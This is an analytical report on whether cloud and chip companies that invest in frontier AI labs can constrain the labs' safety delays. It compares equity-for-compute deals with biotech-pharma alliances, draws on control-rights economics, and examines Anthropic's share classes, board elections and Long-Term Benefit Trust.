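# Do strategic investors constrain the safety decisions of frontier AI labs?

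## How AI labs are funded, and why drug alliances are a useful comparison

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two of the largest. Both need far more computing capacity than they own, so they rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run huge data centres. Both labs have also sold shares to cloud companies and to Nvidia, whose chips fill many of those data centres.

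OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced a $110 billion funding round, lists the company's needs as "compute, distribution, and capital". Amazon, the round's largest investor, now provides all three.

Both labs also say they will slow down or withhold a model if the model looks too dangerous. A lab that does so earns less for a while, and the companies that own part of it and sell it computing power may have reason to object. Whether they can prevent or discourage such a decision depends on the terms of their deals with the lab.

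### Strategic and financial investors

A strategic investor is a shareholder that also supplies, buys from or competes with the company. Google, an Anthropic shareholder, sells the lab cloud capacity and chips, buys its models, and develops the rival Gemini models. Anthropic also has many purely financial investors, which have no such business with it and gain little beyond any rise in the value of their shares. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists venture capital firms such as Sequoia and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

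Suppose a lab postpones a model by three months. A venture investor loses if the delay lowers the lab's value and gains if it averts a disaster. A cloud company that invested in the lab must also consider its other business. The lab may owe it the same amount for computing either way, but the cloud company's customers may be waiting for the new model. If the cloud company also builds models, it might even benefit from a rival's delay. Strategic investors therefore don't necessarily want speed, and Google and Amazon may want different things.

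It has become hard to separate a lab's owners from its suppliers. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought about $26.0 billion of its shares alongside the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). All seven are part of Anthropic's supply chain. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that AMD's purchase partly fulfilled a promise it had made in a hardware supply agreement. Broadcom paid $1 billion for shares and leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion in rent over five years, so it plainly has a much larger interest in Anthropic as a lessor than as a shareholder.

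### Following one dollar

In an equity-for-compute deal, an investor funds a lab and the lab commits to buying computing capacity from that investor. Amazon's deal with Anthropic is a good example.

1. Amazon pays Anthropic a dollar and receives shares, or a loan that can convert into shares.
2. Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's cloud, to train Claude or to run it for customers. The dollar is now Amazon's revenue (not its profit, since Amazon has to pay for chips and electricity).
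3. Amazon offers Claude to businesses through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Those businesses pay for Claude through Amazon, and Anthropic can put its earnings towards more cloud capacity.

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, examined three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The contracts required the labs to spend a large portion of each investment on the investor's cloud, which the report calls "circular spending". The staff thought this might be a way for cloud companies to limit their losses. They also found that the investors had certain rights to a share of the labs' revenue.

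The staff were working from documents that ended in September 2024, and the flow of money between investors and labs has changed since then. Amazon has now invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion, about six times as much, on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Most of what Anthropic will pay Amazon therefore has to come from customers and other investors.

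Many of Anthropic's customers buy through cloud marketplaces run by its investors. Such marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, EconoTimes reports. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts total revenue for that half-year at $16.3 billion, so the marketplaces accounted for nearly $8 billion.

Investors also depend on the labs. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first three months of the year, according to Nolan. A long delay at either lab would affect its investors' results, and presumably a serious accident would too.

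### Who has invested in whom

Announced sums mix money already paid with money only promised, so the figures below are rough. For OpenAI, Microsoft's figure is the FTC's count up to January 2025, and the others are from OpenAI's February 2026 announcement. For Anthropic, Amazon's figure is from EconoTimes, and those for Microsoft and Nvidia are from Nolan and Cape Fear Advisors. Google's figure is the sum of the $2.55 billion the FTC counted up to January 2025, about $10 billion of shares from spring 2026 described by Zinner, and $10 billion at the stock-market listing.

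| Investor | Lab | Invested or promised | What else it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75bn | Cloud capacity, distribution |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50bn | Cloud capacity, distribution |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30bn (2026 round) | Chips |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | $30bn (2026 round) | Data-centre development |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $18bn | Cloud capacity, chips, distribution |
| Google | Anthropic | At least $22.5bn | Cloud capacity, chips, distribution |
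| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5bn promised in 2025; $1bn paid at the listing | Cloud capacity, distribution |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10bn | Chips |

The amounts invested are a poor guide to the size of the stakes, because early money bought a much larger share per dollar. Microsoft's $13.75 billion had become a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, though later funding rounds will have diluted it. Nvidia's $10 billion at Anthropic's listing bought less than 1% of the company. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google held 13.4%.

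SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, fits the comparison with drug alliances least well because it mostly brings money, although Fortune (2025) named it among the partners building OpenAI's infrastructure. Amazon fits it closely. Alongside its investment, it expanded its cloud agreement with OpenAI to as much as $100 billion over eight years and became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, according to People Matters.

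Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI holds a model back and its customers move to Claude, the three investors recover some of what they lose through their stakes in Anthropic. An investor with a stake only in OpenAI would have more reason to complain.

### The decisions at stake

A safety delay is a lab's decision, on safety grounds, to postpone training, hold back a model, restrict who may use it or withdraw it. Postponing training leaves the lab with rented chips it had planned to train on, though it can often use them to serve customers instead. Holding back a finished model means giving up sales after the lab has spent money on training, and a partner with a licence may be able to use the model anyway. If the lab restricts access to vetted security firms, for example, it keeps some of the income. Withdrawing a model that is already on sale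 is probably hardest on the cloud partner, whose customers may have built products around it.

### Veto, cost and anticipation

An investor could constrain any of these decisions through a legal veto, a cost attached to delay, or the lab's expectation that the investor would disapprove. People arguing about investor influence often conflate these mechanisms, which require different evidence.

An investor has a legal veto if a contract, a board seat or a block of votes lets it forbid a decision. This is the easiest form of constraint to check because it must be written down. The FTC's staff found that the cloud companies held consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees", but a right to be consulted is much weaker than a veto. At Anthropic, the investors' formal power appears weak. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders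 of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners". These shares carry a claim on the company's value but no vote in ordinary stockholder decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, has the power to elect a majority of the board.

A lab may be free to delay its work but lose money if it does. The main source of this expense is the minimum-spend commitment (also called take-or-pay), a promise to pay a supplier a fixed sum whether or not the lab uses the capacity. A lab that owes $1 billion a month and postpones a training run by six weeks still owes about $1.5 billion for those weeks. Anthropic has committed $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Its income is less certain than these bills because its customers can leave at any time (Kahn,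 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Staged funding can have a similar effect. An investor promises money in advance but releases it only when the lab meets stated conditions, called milestones, so a delay in meeting them also delays the money. Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank* reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI depends on milestones such as a stock-market listing or technical progress.

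A supplier that owned no shares in the lab could write the same take-or-pay clause, and the lab would face the same financial pressure, so a large bill is not by itself evidence of investor influence. Ownership matters only if it changes the contract's terms or how the supplier responds when the lab asks for relief.

Finally, a lab might anticipate an investor's displeasure and adjust its plans before anyone complains, even without a contract clause or a phone call. Anthropic's managers know that Amazon and Google influence how soon new capacity arrives, how prominently the marketplaces feature Claude, and whether more funding will be available. They might therefore shorten a delay or never propose one, and they might be wrong about what the investor wants. This form of constraint is the hardest to rule out because it leaves little trace. The best available evidence is indirect and comes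 from what labs did when a delay was costly and how their investors then reacted.

### What a drug alliance is

Equity-for-compute deals on this scale are only a few years old, and few have been through a real dispute. Drug alliances have a longer record. In these contracts, a drug company funds a biotechnology firm's research in return for rights to the results, and often buys shares in the firm as well. The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances* compares this to buying a technology on a pay-as-you-go instalment plan.

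Here is an invented example with round numbers. A small firm has a compound that shrinks tumours in mice, and no money to test it in people. A drug company agrees to:

- pay $40 million upfront;
- buy $20 million of the firm's new shares;
- fund the research at $10 million a year;
- pay milestones of $15 million when the first patient receives the drug and $100 million if a regulator approves it;
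- pay a royalty of 8% on sales.

If the drug fails in its first human trial after three years, the drug company has spent $105 million and may recover a little of it by selling the shares. If the drug succeeds and has sales of $500 million a year, the small firm collects the $100 million milestone and then $40 million a year in royalties. The drug company therefore pays most of the price for the right to sell the drug only after seeing that the drug works.

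Suppose a few patients in the trial improve, but two develop liver trouble. The partners could run another trial, lower the dose or give up, and nobody could have written the right choice into the agreement years before. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract because it cannot specify what each party must do in every future situation. The partners can still agree in advance on who will decide. A control right is the right to make a given decision when the contract does not settle it in advance, and negotiators spend much of their effort on dividing these rights.

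Drug alliance agreements also have to cover how the alliance ends. A termination right lets a party end the agreement, either freely or only for a stated cause such as an uncorrected breach. Reversion is the return or transfer of rights in the technology when the agreement ends. Without reversion, a drug company could abandon the compound and still prevent the small firm from taking it elsewhere.

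### How far the comparison holds

An AI lab is in a similar position. Its research is uncertain, and it cannot know in 2026 what a model trained in 2028 will be able to do, or which dangers testing will reveal. Its contracts with investors are therefore incomplete, like those in a drug alliance, and raise the same question of who decides when something alarming happens. In both cases, the partner is large and may compete with the developer. A drug company can have its own cancer drug in trials, and the FTC's staff noted that the cloud companies also build models and could use what they learn from a partner to develop competing products.

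The comparison is weaker for the developer's need for cash. A small biotechnology firm may have a year's money in the bank. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it took in roughly $90 billion more from its public offering a few weeks later. But it lacks computing capacity. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy capacity at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. An investor that can offer only money has little influence over such a company, but one that controls scarce chips and data centres may have a good deal.

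The main difference between drug alliances and investments in AI labs is that a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration approves it, while no American agency has to approve an AI model before a lab releases it. A drug company that pressured its small partner into skipping a safety trial would gain little, because the regulator could refuse the drug. At an AI lab, the decision to hold a model back is often the last check. Drug alliances are therefore good evidence of how partners divide control over research and money, but weaker evidence of how a safety dispute ends when nobody outside the deal can settle it.

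## Who gets to decide: control rights in drug alliances

*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) sets out the standard economic model of how partners in a research contract decide who will own the result. A research firm does the work, and a customer helps pay for it and will use the result. Both can raise the chance of success, the firm through its scientists' effort and the customer through the money, equipment or expertise it puts in. Their contract is incomplete because neither can describe the invention before it exists, but they can agree in advance on who will own it.

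Ownership determines whether the customer has to bargain with the firm once the research succeeds. If the customer owns the invention, it can use it without paying the firm anything more. If the firm owns it, the customer needs a licence. Either side can then hold out for better terms, so the model assumes that they split the value equally. The firm will therefore work harder if it owns the invention, because it expects half the value rather than none.

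*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) explains why a fixed price can fail as an alternative. Under such a contract, the two sides agree on a price years in advance, the firm describes the invention once it exists, and the customer either buys it at that price or turns it down. Suppose the invention is worth $100 million to the customer and the agreed price is $70 million. The customer can turn it down, behave as though it were worthless, and then open new talks in which it pays only $50 million. A court could prevent this by refusing to enforce the second deal. But that deal is voluntary and leaves both sides better off, so a judge may see little reason to forbid it.

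### A worked example

In this invented example, the research firm ought to own the drug but doesn't. The drug would be worth $100 million, and it has a 40% chance of success if both partners do the minimum. The firm's scientists can raise that chance by 30 percentage points by giving the project their full effort, which costs them $10 million in other opportunities. The drug company can raise it by 10 points by lending its own experts, at a cost of $8 million.

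If the firm owns the drug, each side gets half the value of a success. Full effort brings the scientists an extra $15 million on average (30% of $50 million) and costs them $10 million, so they work at full effort. Sending experts would bring the drug company only $5 million, so it doesn't send them. If the drug company owns the drug, the scientists gain nothing from a success and do the minimum. The drug company does send its experts in this case, because they now bring it $10 million.

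| | Research firm owns | Drug company owns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 70% | 50% |
| Research firm's expected gain | $25m | $0 |
| Drug company's expected gain | $35m | $42m |
| Total | $60m | $42m |

The drug creates $18 million more value if the firm owns it. But the drug company is $7 million better off as the owner, so it won't give up ownership for less than that. The firm would pay, but it has no cash. The drug company therefore keeps the drug, which makes the drug less likely to work.

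The firm can't avoid this by promising the drug company a share of its future licence fee. As Tirole points out, the two would bargain over the fee net of that share, so the firm would hold out for a higher fee.

Outside money does solve the problem. Suppose an investor pays the firm $8 million now for 23% of any licence fee. The expected fee is $35 million, so the price is about fair. The firm gives the $8 million to the drug company in exchange for ownership and keeps 77% of any fee, which is still just enough to make full effort worthwhile. A second interested drug company would also help, because each would rather accept a licence deal worth $35 million than lose the project.

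Lack of cash does no such harm when the customer's contribution matters more than the firm's, because the customer is then the better owner anyway. A poor firm also does not always lose out. *The Management of Innovation: Experimental Evidence* (2017) describes a laboratory test of the model with 576 participants. As the model predicts, ownership changed how much people invested and how they divided the revenue. However, communication made it easier for a research unit without cash to obtain ownership.

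### The right to decide and the power to decide

A funder may hold a right and still have little say over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one to his boss, who can overrule him. Either may fail to find out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because a project she picked without that information might be disastrous.

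The boss has all the formal authority. But if she learns the facts 10% of the time and her subordinate learns them 80% of the time, she makes the real choice in 10% of cases and he makes it in 72%. In the other 18%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. Her real authority shrinks further if she has too many projects to oversee or the decision is urgent.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about hierarchies such as a board and its managers, but much of this should apply to a drug company with a veto over its partner's plans. However, the boss in their model defers to her subordinate because even his favourite project is assumed to be worth something to her. A funder that expects to lose from a proposal has no such reason to approve it. Even if it understood neither decision, it might let its partner choose between two compounds but block an expensive pause.

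Formal authority can also reduce how much a boss learns from a subordinate. If the two want different things, the subordinate has a reason to withhold information that would help the boss overrule him. An independent partner can be more open because the boss cannot overrule him. A research firm with early doubts about a drug might therefore share them more readily with a funder that has no veto.

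Dessein's *Information and Control in Alliances and Ventures* applies related ideas to alliances between technology firms and large corporations. In his theory, a firm that accepts a lot of investor control signals that it shares the investor's goals. The investor then trusts the firm more and often interferes less. A long list of investor rights is therefore poor evidence that the investor uses them.

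### Two hundred contracts

In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) tested the 1994 model on 200 alliances that biotechnology firms formed between 1980 and 1995, mostly with drug companies and sometimes with each other. For each contract, they counted how many of 25 control rights went to the partner that provided the money. These rights cover nearly everything the partners might disagree about.

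| Subject | Rights the funder might hold |
|---|---|
| Running the project | Manage clinical trials; develop the manufacturing process; manufacture the product; market it everywhere; market it alone |
| Scope and duration | Expand the alliance; extend it; end it without cause; end particular projects; sublicense; keep a licence after expiry; shelve projects |
| Inventions and publications | Own the patents; own part of them; control patent lawsuits; receive know-how; own the core technology; delay publications; suppress publications |
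| Shares and governance | Control the alliance's top committee; sit on the firm's board; hold shares; join later funding rounds; have its shares registered for sale; buy more shares |

Lerner and Merges also published how often each right appeared alongside each of the others, which allows a rough estimate of how common some of them were. The funder could shelve projects in about nine alliances out of ten, managed the clinical trials in a little over half, and had a seat on the firm's board in only about a fifth. The partners seem to have bargained over many of these rights separately, since only ten of the 300 possible pairs overlapped so much that each right was present at least two-thirds of the time when the other was.

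Richer research firms gave up fewer rights, though the effect, while statistically clear, was small. In one regression on about 180 of the alliances, an extra $87 million of shareholders' equity (assets minus debts, in 1995 dollars) was associated with one fewer right for the funder. That was a lot of money for these firms. Repligen, one of the three companies Lerner and Merges studied closely, was considerably richer than the sample average and had total assets of $41 million.

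The result barely changed when Lerner and Merges adjusted for the year of signing or dropped four rights that often went together with others. It also held when they adjusted for the type of product and for earlier dealings between the partners. But even their fullest regressions explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of rights.

The results on project stage fit the theory less well. Funders tended to get slightly more rights over early projects (a correlation of 0.15), but the theory predicts that research firms keep more control at that stage, when their own effort matters most and a contract can specify least. Lerner and Merges describe the evidence on this point as "more ambiguous". Firms with early projects may also have been poorer, which would confound the comparison.

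Well-funded firms gave up fewer rights the more patents they had, but poor firms, surprisingly, gave up more. Perhaps a poor firm with good patents has more that is worth taking. Lerner and Merges thought the pattern raised doubts about whether partners design alliances to maximise their joint value.

### Three negotiations

A correlation between wealth and control doesn't prove that money buys control, since rich firms may also have better science or better negotiators. The case studies help because they describe what worried the firms at the time.

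ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs into the body, was close to collapse in January 1978. It had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. It had nearly exhausted its credit and could not sell shares to the public. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy provided funding and took almost total control: eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80% of the votes, the right to license and manufacture any ALZA product, and the power to block ALZA's alliances with anyone else.

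Ciba-Geigy had nearly all the formal authority one company can have over another, but much less real authority. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and the two companies quarrelled often. In November 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back.

A shortage of money may not fully explain the terms of ALZA's deal with Ciba-Geigy. ALZA's managers had directed research badly during the 1970s, and Lerner and Merges think Ciba-Geigy may have seen little benefit in leaving them in charge.

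ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, is better evidence that money itself matters. In March 1991 it was deciding whether to form an alliance or sell shares to the public. Its managers feared that a drug company would drag out the talks until ImmuLogic was nearly out of cash and then demand concessions, so they took the company public in May and negotiated afterwards. In December ImmuLogic announced a deal with Marion Merrell Dow in which ImmuLogic kept many rights, including an equal role in planning US marketing.

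Repligen's deal with Eli Lilly in May 1992 was more balanced. The two companies were developing a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks and argued at length over who would manage the clinical trials, marketing and manufacturing. Repligen got a great deal of control over the main drug candidate, though Lilly could review its side projects closely. Lilly got control of marketing, which it knew far more about, and Repligen got control of manufacturing unless it ran into severe difficulties with regulators.

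That exception is the closest thing in the three cases to a safety clause. The partners knew they could not foresee a regulator's objections, so they agreed that serious trouble would change who was in charge. An outside body's action would trigger the change, which made it harder for either partner to invent or deny a problem.

Repligen accepted a royalty of 5% of the sales price, lower than the partners had first planned, in return for control of manufacturing. It would sell the finished drug to Lilly for about 15% of the sales price, which was more than it expected to spend making it. A count of control rights misses trades like this, because a firm that gave up a right may have been well paid for it. Repligen's control also did not keep Lilly in the deal. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 but pulled out three months later, citing a change in its priorities.

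### Deals signed when money is scarce

ImmuLogic could go public in 1991 because investors were eager for new biotechnology shares. Firms that needed money when investors were less eager had less choice. *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) found that small biotechnology firms seemed more likely to fund research through alliances with large companies when the public markets were weak.

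Weak markets also seem to have affected who got control, at least over the most important decisions. Lerner and Merges found no clear link between the state of the market and the total number of rights the funder got. But funders got significantly fewer of the five rights for running the project when biotechnology firms had raised a lot of money from the public in the previous quarter.

In *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, an earlier version of the 2003 article, Lerner and Tsai (2000) followed 200 agreements from 1980 to 1995. Agreements that were signed when outside funding was scarce and gave most of the control to the large company were significantly less successful than other alliances. The partners were also disproportionately likely to renegotiate them if the markets later improved.

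This matches the worked example. A firm without cash accepts the arrangement with the 50% chance of success, and once it can raise money, it has a reason to pay to return to the one with the 70% chance. Desperate firms might instead bring weaker projects, which could also explain the failures. But weak projects less easily explain why the partners rewrote their contracts when the stock market recovered, so the renegotiations are probably better evidence for the theory.

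### Which rights firms want

Inexperienced firms also appear to keep less control. Haeussler and Higgins (2014), in *Strategic Alliances*, report that Higgins (2007), in *The allocation of control rights in pharmaceutical alliances*, found that firms give up control rights when they enter their first alliance.

Haeussler and Higgins questioned whether giving up a right is always a loss. Counting rights, as Lerner and Merges did, gives a committee seat the same weight as ownership of the patents. It also doesn't distinguish a firm that fought for a right and lost from one that never wanted it. So in 2009 they surveyed biotechnology firms in North America and Europe, and analysed the answers of 157 that had already formed an alliance with a drug company. The firms rated eight rights from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important).

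Patent ownership had the highest average rating, at 3.9. The return of product rights when an alliance ends scored 3.6, and marketing rights scored 3.4. The ratings fell into two clusters. Firms that valued patent ownership also tended to value sublicensing, pursuing patent infringers and regaining product rights. Firms that valued marketing rights also tended to value managing clinical trials and controlling initial manufacturing.

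The control rights a firm wanted depended largely on its skills. Firms placed a higher value on rights that matched the skills they had, and those that planned to sell their own products one day already valued the rights they would need to do so. Haeussler and Higgins argue that a right comes with an obligation to make good decisions. A ten-person laboratory that has never run a clinical trial may be wise to let a drug company run its trials.

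The survey records what managers thought the rights were worth before any bargaining, not which rights they ended up with. Still, it suggests that Lerner and Merges' totals overstate how much poor firms lost, because research firms were presumably glad to give up some of the rights that went to the funder.

### Do the findings carry over to AI labs?

If AI labs resemble biotechnology firms, a lab should keep control over its decisions when it has plenty of cash and give it up when it is short. Anthropic has ample cash and its strategic partners hold non-voting shares, so its formal terms fit this pattern. But one lab is weak evidence, and a contract reflects a company's finances at the time of signing. A proper test would compare the terms of each deal with how much cash the lab had when it signed and who else was offering to fund it.

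The size of the effect in Lerner and Merges' regression doesn't carry over to Anthropic, because the firms they studied were thousands of times smaller. Entering Anthropic's cash as total assets gives the funder minus several hundred of the 25 control rights. At most, the direction of the result is useful.

Cash may also be the wrong measure, since Anthropic is short of computing capacity, not money. In the theory, having an alternative protects a research firm. Tirole gives the example of a researcher who can design an invention for one customer or make it useful to several. The flexible design may be worth less in total, but the researcher gets a better price because the customers have to compete. By the same reasoning, a lab that can run its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia should be in a stronger position than an equally rich lab that depends on one of them.

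The difference between formal and real authority probably matters more for AI labs than for most drug alliances. Google, as a rival developer, can judge Anthropic's reasons for a delay far better than a sovereign wealth fund could, so any right it had to object would give it more influence. But an investor that hears of a delay only after the lab has announced it would have to reverse a decision already under way. Aghion and Tirole's analysis implies that such an investor intervenes only when the stakes justify the effort.

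None of this research measured safety. Lerner and Merges' 25 rights do not include a right to stop work because a product looks dangerous or to insist on more testing. The closest are the rights to manage clinical trials, shelve projects and suppress publications. Funders nearly always had the right to shelve projects, so a drug company funding a project could stop it over safety worries. With AI labs, the concern is usually that the lab wants to stop and its investor wants to continue.

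The contracts offer some indirect evidence about that situation. Where the drug company managed the trials and held the manufacturing and marketing rights, a research firm with doubts about its own drug had few contractual means of holding it back. It would have had to persuade its partner or go to the regulator. The data don't show how often such disagreements arose or who prevailed. Success rates don't help much either, because an alliance that ended when the firm discovered a danger in time would presumably count as a failure.

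## Votes, board seats and consultation rights in AI labs

In the drug alliances that Lerner and Merges studied, the funder had a seat on the research firm's board in only about a fifth of cases, and most of its power came from the contract. Strategic investors in AI labs also seem to have little power as shareholders. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, yet neither can vote on ordinary stockholder decisions.

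Outsiders can check investors' rights at Anthropic in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October along with its charter and many of its contracts. OpenAI has published much less. It confidentially filed registration papers in June 2026, according to Fortune's *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026). Most public knowledge of the rights of OpenAI's investors comes from company announcements, an agreement with California's attorney general, and regulators' inquiries.

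### Anthropic's five classes of share

At most companies, an investor that buys more shares gets more votes. Anthropic has separated share ownership from voting power by creating five classes of share, which it describes in the November amendment to its registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes |
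| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Amazon, Google and the other suppliers that bought stock alongside the public offering all hold Class N shares (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

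The exception for votes that the law requires is narrow. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class of shares vote on a charter change that would harm that class in particular. Amazon could use such a vote to protect its shares, but not to get a model released.

A Class N share generally converts to a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold a million shares to a pension fund, the fund would get a million votes that Google never had. This makes the shares easier to sell without giving Google any influence over elections. It also leaves the founders' 50.1% unchanged, because the new votes dilute only those of other Class A holders.

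Google could still threaten to sell its shares, and a large sale might push down the price. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the shares the suppliers bought at the listing carry no lock-up (a promise not to sell for a set period), although securities law restricts how soon the buyers can resell them to the public. Carrying out the threat would be expensive, since an investor with a stake worth more than $100 billion loses a lot if the price falls while it is selling.

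Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, compares the two companies' non-voting stakes to Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Microsoft also took non-voting shares. A competitor's stake probably worries antitrust regulators less if it carries no votes, so Amazon and Google may have wanted this restriction as much as Anthropic did.

### The limits on Amazon's and Google's stakes

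Contracts limit Amazon to owning 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits do little to stop one that wants a larger stake.

Amazon's limit applies when it converts its notes, which are loans to Anthropic that can become about 1.84 billion shares. Anthropic issued about 293 million of those shares at the listing, and Amazon kept the rest as notes because it chose not to waive the limit. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit, and Anthropic must repay in cash whatever is left at maturity. If Amazon converted everything, it would own 23.6% of the company.

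The contract presumably applies its 12% limit to Amazon's share of a total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon already owns 14.6%, and if only issued shares counted, it would have been over the limit before it converted any notes.

Google's limit works similarly. If its purchase at the listing had taken it over the threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and lent Anthropic the remaining money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Fortune (2026), drawing on court documents, had earlier described a hard cap of 15%. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google also had no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

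Even without the limits, a bigger stake would bring no more votes. Amazon could own nearly a quarter of Anthropic and still have no say in who runs it, but it would have more money at stake in each decision and so more reason to use whatever informal influence it has.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors and can remove them. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, which the founders control through their single share. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trust may not be completely free to choose who fills it.

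Even if a safety delay led every Class A stockholder to vote for new directors, they would have only 49.9% of the vote for three of the seven board seats and would win none of them. Amazon and Google could not help them, because their shares don't count toward the vote. Only the trust and the founders, acting together, could replace the whole board.

Two agreements with charities that own Anthropic shares further strengthen the founders' position. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the agreements irrevocably give the charities' votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

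Investors had slightly more power before the listing. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) writes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm with no cloud business to protect. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions listed in an unpublished agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board.

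Anthropic's charter once contained a rule that came closer to an investor veto than anything else in the company's known history. It was weak because a large enough majority of directors could go ahead without Razavi's agreement, and it was gone from the charter by October 2026. Nobody outside the company knows whether the rule ever covered decisions to release or delay a model.

Investors also have no part in choosing the trustees. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

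Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has also joined recently. In October the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026).

### Who could overrule the trust

The trust protects Anthropic from its investors only if they can't remove it, and for several years outsiders couldn't tell whether they could. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which a supermajority of stockholders acted as a safeguard against the trustees. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

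AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, objected that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust. Anthropic had not published the details, and the blog argued that the company had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was serious because, if Amazon's and Google's shares had counted towards the supermajority, the two companies might have been able to threaten the trust, which elects most of the board.

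The charter that loops examined in early October 2026 gave stockholders no way to override the trust without the trust's consent. Loops suspected that the trust agreement, then unpublished, gave them one. Anthropic published its trust and founder agreements with the registration statement a few weeks later.

Mowshowitz read the registration statement and concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees would presumably use their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Rijo reports that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses those shares. A rival therefore could not collect votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

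The critics were therefore right that the trust does not have final authority, but its weakness gives power to Anthropic's employees and doesn't seem to give any to strategic investors. The employees' interests may sometimes match Amazon's, since many own shares that could lose value if a delay lets a competitor get ahead. But Amazon could not outvote them, so it would have to persuade them.

Critics also question who the trustees are and how they act. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which raises doubts about the trust's independence. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, describing the arrangement as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for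 good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

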